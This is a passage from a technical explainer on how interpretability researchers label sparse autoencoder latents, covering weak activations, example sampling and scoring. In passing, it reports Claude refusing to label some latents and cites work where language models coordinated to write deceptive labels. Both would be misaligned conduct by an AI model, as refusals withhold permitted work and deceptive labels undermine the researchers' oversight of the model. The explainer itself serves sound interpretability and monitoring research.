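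Some latents may also never fire on the texts searched. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large web collection, using an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired, which left nearly 20,000 with no examples to base a label on, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a smaller SAE of 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. The researchers suggest that the larger SAE had learned more latents specific to particular datasets. Searching more text would help, since a latent that fires once in 20 million tokens will eventually turn up.

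For latents that do fire, ranking each kind of text separately, as the BERT study did, makes more sense than pooling everything into one list. Legal texts then compete only with other legal texts, and a label has to fit the top examples from both legal texts and novels. This can rule out a label that holds for only one corpus. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, it can't show how the model uses the direction, which requires an experiment on the model.

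## What do latents respond to at ordinary activation levels?

Even within a single corpus, a list of top-activating examples covers only a small part of what a latent responds to. Learning about the rest requires sampling activations across the whole range and checking each one for the labelled concept. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2023 for concepts that a simple program can recognise, and in 2024 for concepts that need a judge. Both times, the labels fitted strong activations well and weak ones less well. Researchers still disagree about how much the weak activations matter.

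### Arabic script

The 2023 test used a tiny model. Bricken and colleagues trained a language model whose only layer had 512 neurons, and then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activity of those neurons. One of them was the Arabic-script latent, which fires on text in Arabic, Persian and Urdu. To check thousands of its activations without reading them, the researchers gave every token s a score:

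score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

Here P(s | Arabic script) is how often the token occurs in Arabic-script text, and P(s) is how often it occurs in all the training text. A token equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and a score of 0. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that occurs only in Arabic-script text is about 770 times as common there as in the training text overall. With natural logarithms, its score is about 6.6, the highest possible.

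By these scores, only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the latent were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that activated it strongly. But even the tokens that barely activated it were about 190 times as likely to be in Arabic script as a random token.

There also can't be very many of the weakest activations, because 81% of all the latent's activations were on Arabic script. If every activation came from a group that was either 25% or 98% Arabic, the 25% group would make up only about 23% of the total. So a typical activation of this latent does fit the label. When activations are weighted by size, most of the total also comes from Arabic script.

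Some of the weak activity outside Arabic script was probably due to chance in training. The researchers retrained the language model from a different random start, trained a new SAE on it, and looked for the latent whose activations most resembled the original's. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the new latent was more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1.

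The researchers also deleted the latent's contribution to the model's internal activity, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, both in examples with strong activations and in examples with activations about half as strong. The effect was larger where the latent was more active. Half strength is still far above "barely active", so the experiment provides little evidence about the range in which most activations were off-label.

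### When the test is at fault

An activation that fails a mechanical test is not always evidence against the label. Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They measured how closely each latent's activations matched the test results and examined why the two differed.

| Latent | Correlation with the test | A main source of disagreement |
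|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The test rejects sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | The latent is silent on some Arabic tokens, where other latents fire |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | A second latent covers the first part of characters that span two tokens |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The test also accepts other strings, such as hexadecimal numbers |

The DNA latent is the clearest case. Its test accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. All ten random examples with activations above 6.0 were DNA sequences, but at lower levels the test often rejected the text. The researchers read examples on which the latent and the test disagreed, and in all but two the latent had correctly picked out DNA. Even a single space, as in "TGG AGT", made the test reject a sequence. The latent also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", which is not DNA but indicates that DNA comes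 next.

The Hebrew latent did respond weakly to other languages, especially ones with their own scripts. But many of the strong activations counted as errors were on spaces and punctuation, which Hebrew shares with other scripts. Measured specificity can therefore be too low, and the only way to find out by how much is to read a sample of the mismatches.

### Eleven intervals

Most concepts have no mechanical test. For example, Bricken and colleagues note that no list of characters could identify text about fantasy games. To cover a wider sample, one of the researchers scored latents and neurons by hand without knowing which were which. The team thought its earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples, because many neurons that respond to several concepts seem to respond to only one when judged by those examples alone.

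The annotator therefore worked through samples from 11 equally wide intervals of activation and scored how well each interval fitted an overall description of the unit. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for a latent's interval was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator could not suggest what it responded to. Among the latents, intervals with higher activations fitted the descriptions better than those with lower ones.

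That median of 12 is taken over intervals, though, not activations. Suppose a latent has 1,000 activations, with 900 in the lowest interval and 100 spread over the ten above it. If the lowest interval has a score of 3 and the others each have a score of 12, the median score across intervals is 12, but the median activation is in the interval with a score of 3. The researchers acknowledged that some unrelated concepts might be present among the low activations.

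### Grading the Golden Gate Bridge latent

A latent from the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet made this problem widely known. Its top-activating examples were about the Golden Gate Bridge. A score based on characters would not work, since a passage can refer to the bridge without naming it, or contain the word "gate" or "bridge" without referring to it. So the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, to grade passages on the following scale.

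| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label is vaguely related, or related only to text some way from the active token |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The label clearly identifies the active text |

They drew about 1,000 of the latent's activations from the text used to train the SAE, and plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation. Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and the grader rated them as highly consistent with the label. Weaker activations also occurred on references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

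The researchers checked some of the grades by hand. They also graded three other latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, and found the same decline. They chose all four latents because their meanings seemed straightforward. This makes the grading more reliable, but it also means the results can't be assumed to hold for latents in general. Labels for more obscure latents would probably fit worse.

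### Four explanations for the decline

The causes that Templeton and colleagues suggested for weak off-label activations each make a different prediction about what the weak examples should look like.

If activation strength reflects the model's confidence that the text is about the bridge, weak activations should mostly occur on ambiguous passages, such as a story set in San Francisco that mentions "the bridge." The share of passages that are about the bridge should also rise steadily with activation strength.

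If a latent fires strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, the weak passages should be visibly related to the label. The bridge latent, for example, appeared to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Such passages should usually score a 1 or a 2, so this explanation doesn't easily account for passages that score 0.

An imperfect dictionary, or interference between directions, would produce weakly activating examples with no sensible connection to the label. Another training run would then often produce different off-label examples. The second Arabic-script latent fits this explanation because it was cleaner at low activations than the first.

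Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that only the weak examples reveal. The transit infrastructure latent, for example, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers presented this as still somewhat connected to the label. But through-holes, like the tunnels and wormholes that also activate this latent, are ways of getting through something, so "transit" may be too narrow.

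More than one of these explanations can apply to the same latent, perhaps at different activation levels. Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weakest activations. They expected these to mean little, and had seen that rounding them down to zero could make latents more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error.

### The case against the name

In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi (2024) objected to naming latents after their highest-activating examples. He accepted that the Golden Gate Bridge latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but pointed out that very few of its activations are that high.

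Aizi estimated by eye from the plot that at least 90% of the activations, and perhaps 99%, were in the lower part of the range, where the label did not fit. He argued that the median activation was on a passage that the paper's own scale would rate as irrelevant to the bridge. He compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is true of water in extreme conditions but doesn't describe what it usually does.

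Aizi also thought that the way Anthropic displayed its results made the problem hard to see. Its latent browser showed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation. If 99% of a latent's activations are in the lowest of ten intervals, nine-tenths of the examples come from the remaining 1%. He suggested dividing the activations into deciles, ten groups of equal size, or at least labeling each interval with its share of the activations.

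He made the same criticism of Anthropic's best-known demonstration, in which Templeton and colleagues fixed a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest recorded activation and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. A weak activation might be a tenth of the maximum, so the experiment used a value about 100 times as large. The result is good evidence about the latent's effect at extreme values, but most of its activations are far weaker.

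The experiment is still relevant to weak activations. In the decoder formula, a latent always adds a multiple of the same direction, so a weak activation pushes the model's internal vector the same way as a strong one, but less far. Later layers have thresholds of their own, though, so their response is not always proportional to the push. A weak activation may not make the model even slightly more likely to mention the bridge, or its effect may depend on what else is in the text.

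### Rare subjects and false alarms

The bridge latent's low specificity may be largely due to how rarely the bridge comes up. For comparison, the 19% of the Arabic-script latent's activations that fell outside Arabic script can cover at most about 0.03% of tokens.

Suppose that one token in a million is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a latent fires on all of them. If it also fired on 3 in 10,000 other tokens, it would have about 300 irrelevant activations for every relevant one, a specificity of roughly 0.3%. To reach even 10%, it would have to fire on irrelevant text less than one-thirtieth as often as the Arabic-script latent might. A latent can therefore be extremely selective even when most of its activations are on text that doesn't match its label.

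Templeton and colleagues tested a latent for errors in computer code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on attempts to divide by zero and on other mistakes, so "code error" seemed a good label. Aizi argued that a system that shut down an AI whenever this latent fired would still produce too many false alarms, because the latent also fires on many things that are not code errors.

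A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Aizi noted that it would also miss some real errors. Suppose the latent fires 1,000 times, with 95 real errors among its 100 strong activations and 45 among its 900 weak ones. An alarm that responds to every activation is right 140 times out of 1,000. An alarm that responds only to strong activations is right 95 times out of 100 but misses 45 of the 140 errors, or about a third, as well as any error where the latent doesn't fire.

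Aizi thought that labels based on top examples were less of a problem for steering, where researchers push a latent to an extreme value and the top of its range is what matters.

### Do weak activations matter to the model?

Some commenters on the post agreed that the top examples shouldn't decide a latent's name, but thought that counting activations exaggerated the problem. Removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. One commenter therefore proposed measuring how much of the latent's total activation comes from text about the bridge, which is the second of the three measures in the volcano example.

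Whether this justifies keeping the label depends on what share of activations fit it, which Aizi could only estimate by eye. Suppose the strong activations fit the label and average 70% of the maximum, while the weak ones do not fit and average 10%. If a tenth of all activations are strong, they supply 44% of the summed activation. If only one in a hundred is strong, they supply about 7%, and squaring every activation raises their share to just a third. Estimates of "at least 90%" and "99%" for the share that does not fit therefore lead to very different conclusions about the label.

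Bricken and colleagues had also argued that large activations matter most. In their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the next-word prediction is nearly proportional to its activation, which strongly supports the claim. For models with many layers, they had only partial evidence and said they knew of no conclusive argument.

The small effects of weak activations can also add up, because many latents are active at once. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the average token activated up to 300 latents. Less than 10% of the bridge latent's activations are in the range where its label fits. If that were typical, fewer than 30 of those 300 labels would be reliable on an average token. A researcher who listed every active latent to see what the model was representing would then mostly read labels that did not apply.

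As a simple remedy for such lists, Aizi suggested treating a latent as active only when its activation exceeds about half its maximum. But that might leave many tokens with no active latents to interpret. In his post, he asked Anthropic to publish the share of tokens on which at least one latent is that active.

There is a more serious objection to ignoring weak activations, which came up in the same discussion. Researchers want to use latents to trace circuits, the chains of steps through which a model turns earlier results into later ones, and a later step may depend on a weak activation. Suppose that a later latent combines the bridge latent, g, with one for positive feelings, p:

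c = ReLU(g + p − 0.5)

A cheerful passage about the bridge, with g = 0.9 and p = 0.4, gives c = 0.8, and "enthusiasm for the Golden Gate Bridge" seems a good description of c. A cheerful passage about something else might have g = 0.2 and p = 0.4, which gives c = 0.1. In the second passage, c fires only because g is weakly active, since p alone is below the threshold. A reader couldn't tell from the label for g why c fires there.

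A model might represent a coding error, or deception, through weak activations of several latents whose labels mention neither. One reply cited Anthropic's experiments with the code-error latent as evidence against this. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude faulty code and forced the latent to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. That suggests the latent carried most of the information about the error.

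The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers set the latent to minus five times its maximum, a value that a ReLU latent can never reach by itself. This pushes the model's internal vector strongly away from "error" and could cancel weaker signals from other latents. Setting the latent to zero would better test whether those signals exist.

### Finding the odd one out, decile by decile

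Paulo and Belrose's intruder test gives more recent evidence about weak activations, and it uses deciles, as Aizi recommended. The four activating passages in each round come from a single decile, so the average over deciles gives each activation equal weight.

People averaged 65% accuracy overall and 78% when the four passages came from the highest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20% better on the highest decile than on the lowest, but even on the lowest it was well above the 20% expected from guessing. So passages that activate a latent weakly also usually have something in common that a reader can recognise.

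Latents vary widely around these averages. Accuracy for the most interpretable group stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, while accuracy for the other groups fell more sharply from the top decile to the bottom. A reader who saw only top examples would have trouble telling these groups apart, because they differ most at the activation levels that top examples leave out.

There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to the bridge latent. The SAEs kept only the 32 largest activations on each token, which removed many faint activations that an SAE with up to 300 active latents would keep. Even the lowest decile may therefore be relatively clean. The test also ignores labels, so the passages in a weak decile can belong together without fitting a label written from the top examples.

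Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same test on a model that predicts protein structures, and 17 of 141 latents passed. However, a simple rule based only on which amino acids the latent had marked did slightly better than the language model used as the judge.

### Comparing strong and weak examples directly

To find out whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates, Paulo and Belrose changed the test so that all five passages activated the latent. Four came from one activation decile and the fifth from another, and the language model Llama 3.1 70B had to find the fifth. If a latent only marked whether one concept was present, strongly and weakly activating passages would look alike, and accuracy would stay near the 20% expected from guessing.

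| The other four passages | The odd passage | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one decile, averaged over all deciles | Does not activate the latent | People | 65% |
| From one of the highest deciles | Does not activate the latent | People | 78% |
| From the highest decile | From the lowest decile | Llama 3.1 70B | 51% |
| From a low decile | From a high decile | Llama 3.1 70B | About 13% |

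Llama found a weak passage among four strong ones about half the time. It should have done so far less often if each latent marked a single concept as present or absent, so Paulo and Belrose concluded that most of the latents don't work that way. They also found no clear evidence of latents that perfectly track the intensity of a concept. If the latents did that, a strong passage among weak ones should have been about as easy to find as a weak passage among strong ones.

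Llama did worse than chance at finding the one strong passage among four weak ones, probably because the strong passage was the clearest example of what all five had in common, so Llama chose a less clear one. This also suggests that few of the latents behaved like the volcano example, since a capable language model should fairly easily find one passage about a volcano among four about earthquakes. The results fit better with a weak range that contains fainter or more mixed versions of the strong pattern than with one that contains a distinct second concept.

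The researchers also tried a method that takes less compute, in which a small model measured how similar the passages were. This method could hardly tell deciles apart, even distant ones, except for the highest, which is where top-activating examples come from. Comparisons with the highest decile scored between 0.64 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The small model's similarity measurements depend little on the exact token on which the latent fires, so the method may have missed differences among the lower deciles.

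A latent's full range of activations can also be more informative than a single label suggests. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared how a unit's activations are distributed for different concepts, using five datasets and the models Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. The distributions for different concepts were easier to tell apart in SAE latents than in the models' own neurons. They then used these distributions to decide how strongly to suppress a unit to remove a concept from the model's output. Of the methods they compared, this one damaged the model's general ability to predict text the least and was still highly effective at removing the concept.

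## Which examples should the labeller see?

A labelling model usually reads a few dozen passages, so whoever sets it up has to choose how many should show strong activations and how many weak ones. Adding more passages soon stops helping. When Paulo and colleagues showed their labeller 10, 20, 40 and 60 examples of each latent, the median detection scores were 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73, respectively.

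### Five ways to fill the list

The volcano latent shows how the schemes differ. It has 10,000 activations, of which 909 are on volcanoes at a value of 0.7 and 9,091 are on earthquakes at 0.1. With 20 places to fill, the schemes give on average:

| Scheme | Volcanoes | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Top only | 20 | 0 |
| Uniform random: every activation has the same chance | 2 | 18 |
| Quantile: two from each tenth of the activations | 2 | 18 |
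| Importance-weighted: chance proportional to activation | 8 | 12 |
| Mixture: ten from the top, ten uniform random | 11 | 9 |

Top-only sampling shows the labeller no earthquake examples. Uniform random sampling reflects how often the latent fires on each subject, but it has a 15% chance of including no volcano examples. Quantile sampling cuts that risk to under 1%, because it always takes two examples from the strongest tenth of activations, where roughly 90% are about volcanoes. Uniform and quantile sampling both usually miss the extreme end of the range, as each has only about a 4% chance of including any of the 20 strongest activations.

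Importance-weighted sampling gives each subject a share of the examples equal to its share of the summed activation, which is 41% for volcanoes here. The proportion of weak examples depends on the latent. For the ten values from 0.2 to 10.0 in the earlier example, the two strongest would take 70% of the draws and the five weakest only 10%. If a latent has a long tail of high values, the sample can look much like a list of only the top examples.

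Researchers often mix top-activating examples with others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, bases labels on top-activating and importance-weighted passages, so both parts of the list favour strong activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activations, so two-thirds of a full list is drawn from the whole range. For the volcano latent, this mixture would give about 12 volcano examples and 18 earthquake examples.

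The choice matters less for very rare latents. The examples in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* come from about 500,000 tokens of text. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would have about 50 activations in that sample, so the ten strongest would be a fifth of them.

### Twelve passages

An invented latent illustrates how these differences affect a label. It fires on the first nine of these passages but not on the last three.

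| | Passage | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The airline cancelled our flight while we were boarding. | 9.5 |
| 2 | Fog forced Oslo airport to cancel all flights. | 9.0 |
| 3 | They cancelled my connecting flight, so I slept at the gate. | 8.5 |
| 4 | The band cancelled the rest of its tour. | 5.0 |
| 5 | The referee called off Saturday's match because of snow. | 4.0 |
| 6 | She cancelled the wedding and lost the deposit. | 3.0 |
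| 7 | The council put off its vote until Monday. | 1.0 |
| 8 | The lecture has moved to Thursday. | 0.6 |
| 9 | The museum closes on Tuesdays in winter. | 0.4 |
| 10 | Our flight landed on Friday morning. | 0 |
| 11 | Cancel the common factor to simplify the fraction. | 0 |
| 12 | The soup needs more salt. | 0 |

Each scheme picks three activating passages. The draws below are possible ones, and the labels are what a sensible reader might write.

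| Scheme | Passages | Label | Activating passages it fits | Silent passages it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 1, 2, 3 | cancelled flights | 3 of 9 | none |
| Uniform random | 5, 8, 9 | days of the week | 4 of 9 | passage 10 |
| Quantile | 2, 5, 8 | events cancelled or moved to another time | 8 of 9 | none |
| Importance-weighted | 1, 3, 6 | cancelled flights and events | 6 of 9 | none |
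| Mixture: strongest plus two at random | 1, 6, 7 | cancelled or postponed plans | 7 of 9 | none |

The uniform draw is unlucky but not rare, since 24% of such draws contain no cancelled flight. Another 32% contain one passage from each third of the range, as the quantile draw always does. The importance-weighted draw is typical. The three flight passages account for 66% of the summed activation and the three weakest passages for 5%, so importance-weighted draws seldom include passages like the moved lecture.

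Passages that the latent doesn't fire on can also change the label. If the labeller had seen passage 10 along with the uniform draw, it could have ruled out "days of the week", because the passage mentions Friday and the latent doesn't fire on it. It might then have written "things called off, moved or closed", which fits all nine activating passages. Passage 12 would not have helped, because we wouldn't expect a latent for days of the week to fire on a passage about soup.

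Non-activating passages are less useful with the top-only list. Passages 1 to 3 are all about flights and all contain the word "cancel", so the label could be "flights", "the word cancel" or "cancelled flights". Passage 10 rules out "flights" and passage 11 rules out "the word cancel", but the remaining label still misses six of the nine activating passages. The labeller would need to see another activating passage to learn that this label is too narrow, because non-activating passages can only show that a label is too broad.

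### A comparison on real latents

Paulo and colleagues compared three of these schemes: top only, uniform random and quantile sampling. They used more than 500 latents to test their design choices, and ran this comparison on an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each label, from 40 examples in the standard set-up, and also acted as the judge. They tested each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile of activation, and 100 non-activating ones.

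They also reported two scores besides detection. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that the label describes. For the embedding score, a small model measures how similar each passage is to the label, and the score is higher if activating passages are more similar. The medians were:

| Examples shown to the labeller | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
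|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Uniform random | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Quantile | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These differences are small. Detection scores for the middle half of the latents ran from about 0.62 to 0.84 under every scheme. Using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to write the labels had a larger effect, lowering the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. Top-only labels even had the highest embedding scores, perhaps because a short, concrete label is easier to match to a passage by general similarity.

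The gap is widest for fuzzing, but fuzzing is also the least reliable of these scores for a single latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that just rewording a label changed the fuzzing scores so much that their ICC was about 0.25 for both models, compared with more than 0.8 for detection. Taking the median over hundreds of latents evens out much of this noise, but the larger fuzzing gap is still only weak evidence that the schemes differ more than the detection scores suggest.

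The medians also don't show a trade-off. With top-only labels, the judge was better at rejecting non-activating passages but worse at recognising activating ones outside the top of the range, especially in the lowest deciles. Accuracy also fell there with labels from the other two schemes, but by less. Because half of the test passages activate the latent, a gain on one half can offset a loss on the other. For instance, a judge that recognises 50 of the 100 activating passages and rejects 94 of the 100 others scores 0.72, while one that recognises 60 and rejects 88 scores 0.74.

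Paulo and colleagues describe this as higher specificity and lower sensitivity for the top-only labels. They treat the label as a predictor of the latent, whereas the latent is usually treated as a predictor of the labelled concept. The share of a latent's activations that fit its label is therefore what they call the label's sensitivity, but in the usual terms it is the latent's specificity to the concept. They add that a test using only the strongest activations would have missed the effect.

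### A buffer and some leftovers

Two latents from the same paper show what each kind of failure looks like.

The labeller described latent 209 in layer 8 from its top examples as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, with uses in chemistry and computing. When it was given examples from the whole activation range, its label also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. The latent seems to respond to the letters "buff" at least as much as to the idea of a buffer, and the top examples happened to come from just one word that contains those letters.

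For latent 293 in layer 32, however, the labeller did better with the top examples. From them it produced a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. From randomly sampled examples, it produced a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than a random label.

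The test for latent 293 drew equally on all ten deciles, so a detection score of 0.89 means that the judge, given the food label, recognised at least 78 of the 100 activating passages. Most of the weaker passages must therefore have fitted the label, even though the labeller couldn't find the pattern in a random sample.

This is a good argument for mixtures, in which strong examples make the pattern visible and weaker ones show how far it extends. But the three-way comparison did not include a mixture, so it can't confirm that mixtures work better.

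Another option is to write one label from the top examples and one from examples across the whole range, then keep whichever scores better on a test that covers every decile. This would have picked the right label for both latents. Scoring would account for most of the cost. At the paper's prices, labelling 100,000 latents costs about $20, while a detection test with 100 passages per latent costs $588 using Llama 3.1 70B.

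Weak examples are probably most useful for latents that behave consistently. In the intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, passages from the low deciles were hard to recognise for the less interpretable latents. A labeller given many passages like these could easily write another label about prepositions.

### Examples stronger than any in the corpus

If strong examples make a pattern visible, even stronger ones might give better labels. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested this with generated text. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write a short text that activates it. They ran each text through the unmodified model and gave the copy a higher reward the more closely that model's internal vector on one of the text's last tokens pointed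 in the direction.

The researchers tested the generator on 512 latents from an SAE that it had not seen in training. They also searched 10 million tokens of web text for the passage that activated each latent most strongly. For 31% of the latents, the best of eight generated texts produced a stronger activation than that passage. The figure was 14% with one generated text per latent and 46% with 64.

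They then had Claude Sonnet 5 write labels from 16 examples per latent. One set of labels used the 16 strongest corpus passages, each from a different document, and another used the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts. Two more sets used generated texts chosen for variety instead of strength. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge and saw 20 activating passages and 20 others for each latent.

| Examples shown to the labeller | Detection | Activating passages recognised | Other passages rejected |
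|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest corpus passages | 0.81 | 71% | 91% |
| Strongest generated texts | 0.68 | 38% | 99% |
| Generated texts with the most varied words | 0.69 | 40% | 98% |

Labels written from generated texts were much too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found the same trade-off, but here it was far larger, and the loss extended to strong activations. With these labels, the judge recognised 27 percentage points fewer of the passages in the weakest of four activation bands than with the corpus labels, and 29 points fewer in the strongest. A label written from extreme texts can therefore fail to cover even ordinary strong examples.

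De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. The training reward favours the single best-aligned text, so the generator tends to keep writing the same kind of text. On a measure that roughly counts the distinct texts in a set of eight, generated sets scored 2.2 and corpus sets 2.9. Choosing the most varied of the 64 texts barely helped. This may be because all 64 texts for a latent show the same facet of it, though the researchers did not test this.

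For example, the strongest generated text activated latent 68830 at 16.98, above the corpus maximum of 15.71. But the top four generated texts were all near-copies of one sentence about an analysis identifying "dozens" or "numerous" known things. Claude's label for them described a recurring template about analyses that discover known and novel compounds, and it scored 0.62. The top corpus passages, on disease genes, a cancer drug and new genetic variants, led to a label about scientific discovery that scored 0.88.

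The result was not always so one-sided. Latent 39321 responds to the word "perpetuate". The corpus passages that activated it most strongly were about perpetuating stereotypes and conflict, so the labeller wrote that the word typically appears with negative conditions. The generated texts mentioned earthquakes and future generations instead, and the label based on them also included "propagate". That label scored 0.88, against 0.72 for the label based on corpus passages. However, the researchers selected this latent from the generator's best cases.

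The experiment's setup favours the corpus labels, because the test passages also came from a corpus and the 16 corpus passages contained almost twice as much text as the generated ones (about 1,020 tokens against 545). Claude refused to label some latents, more often when it saw generated text, so the direct comparison covers 453 of the 512. If refusals count as guesses, the gap is slightly wider, at 0.81 to 0.66.

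The corpus list in this experiment contained only top-activating passages. Its labels did better because those passages were more varied, not because they covered the weak range. The judge recognised only 37% of activating passages in the weakest band.

### Do non-activating examples help?

Jiang and colleagues show the labeller ten activating and ten non-activating passages and ask for the most specific and concise property that the activating passages have and the others lack. They also tell it to read the words before each marked token, because a latent may respond to a phrase that ends there.

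Random non-activating passages will rarely be similar enough to the activating ones to help the labeller choose between possible labels. In the earlier "bank" example, if one non-activating passage in 1,000 contained the word, a random sample of ten would have about a 1% chance of including such a passage. Passages that resemble the activating ones would be more useful, such as texts that activate a latent with a similar direction. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding counterexamples this way, though to test labels rather than to write them.

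There is little direct evidence that non-activating examples improve labels. Paulo and colleagues compared sampling schemes but varied only the activating examples. Jiang and colleagues reused existing labels in most of their experiments, so their results are weak evidence either way.

The generated-text experiment gives a rough idea of how much it could help to show the labeller non-activating examples. The labeller saw only activating examples, yet with the corpus labels the judge already rejected 91% of the passages that did not activate the latent. Rejecting all of them would raise the detection score from 0.81 to about 0.85. Recognising every activating passage would raise it to about 0.96, but non-activating examples could make those passages harder to recognise by pushing the labeller towards narrower labels.

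The latent's activation was exactly zero on half of the passages the judge had to reject, and closer to its threshold on the other half. None of these passages were chosen to look like a match for the label. Labels may do worse on passages chosen that way, and showing the labeller non-activating examples could make more of a difference there.

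## Why can a wrong label score well?

A wrong label can score well because common tests contain few of the texts that would reveal the error. If a label is too narrow, like "cancelled flights" for a latent that also fires on postponed votes, the error shows up only if the test includes some of the latent's weaker activations. If a label is too broad, like "the word bank" for a latent that fires only on riverbanks, the error shows up only if the test includes texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

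### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers score a label by giving it to a judge, usually a language model, which has to predict something about the latent's activations without access to them.

| Score | What the judge predicts | How researchers compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation on each token of a text | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | Which of several texts activate the latent | Share of correct answers |
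| Fuzzing | Whether the marks in a text are on the tokens where the latent fires | Share of correct answers |

OpenAI's 2023 scores for GPT-2 neurons came from simulation. It is the most detailed of the three tests, but strong activations dominate the result. The volcano latent from earlier fires at 0.7 on one volcano for every ten earthquakes at 0.1, and is silent on almost everything else. Suppose a judge with the label "volcanoes" predicts 1 for volcanoes and 0 for everything else. The correlation is then about

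0.7 / √(0.7² + 10 × 0.1²) = 0.7 / √0.59 ≈ 0.91

even though the label fits only one activation in eleven. "Volcanoes and earthquakes" fits all of them but scores worse. The label doesn't mention that volcanoes activate the latent more strongly, so a judge might predict the same value for both, and the correlation would then be only about 0.67.

Fuzzing has a different weakness. It is a good test of whether a label picks out the right words, but a poor test of whether the label is too broad. In *DECODE*, every text in the fuzzing test activates the latent, and the judge only has to tell correct marks from random ones. For the riverbank latent, the label "the word bank" can get a perfect fuzzing score because the test includes no passages about money. A label that does well on detection but badly on fuzzing probably describes the general subject of the passages and misses the specific tokens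 that the latent activates on.

The judge may also be the model that wrote the label. *DECODE* used Llama 3.1 70B as one of its three labellers and as its judge. The paper acknowledges that this could favour Llama's own labels, but says that yes-or-no questions should reduce the problem. It also cites earlier work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

### Fourteen texts

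What a detection score means depends on the mix of texts. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use 14 texts of 128 tokens for each latent: the two with the highest activations, two importance-weighted ones and ten random ones. GPT-4o mini is the judge, and an SAE's score comes from a sample of 1,000 latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the score as

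score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of texts, yₘ is 1 if text m activates the latent and 0 otherwise, and ŷₘ is the judge's answer. The term in brackets counts as 1 when the two agree. If none of the ten random texts activates the latent, the possible scores include:

| The judge answers "yes" to | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every text | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| No text | 10 of 14 | 71% |
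| Only the two top texts | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| The two top texts and one importance-weighted text | 13 of 14 | 93% |
| All four activating texts and no others | 14 of 14 | 100% |

A useless label can therefore score 71% if it leads the judge to answer "no" every time. A label that fits only the two strongest examples scores 86%.

The label "volcanoes" would score even higher, at 92% on average, because the two top texts are about volcanoes and each importance-weighted text has a 41% chance of being about them. In the balanced test that Paulo and colleagues used, the label would fit about nine of the 100 activating texts and score 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

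Some latents are common enough to fire on at least one of the ten random texts. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its activations are scattered at random, it fires on about 1% of 128-token texts. At one token in 1,000, it fires on about 12% of them, and ten random texts would include at least one that activates it 72% of the time. These percentages are probably too high, because real activations tend to cluster in relevant passages. A random text that activates the latent will usually do so weakly, so a narrow label can lose a point if the test counts that text as activating. SAEBench may therefore test labels on weak activations better for common latents than for rare ones.

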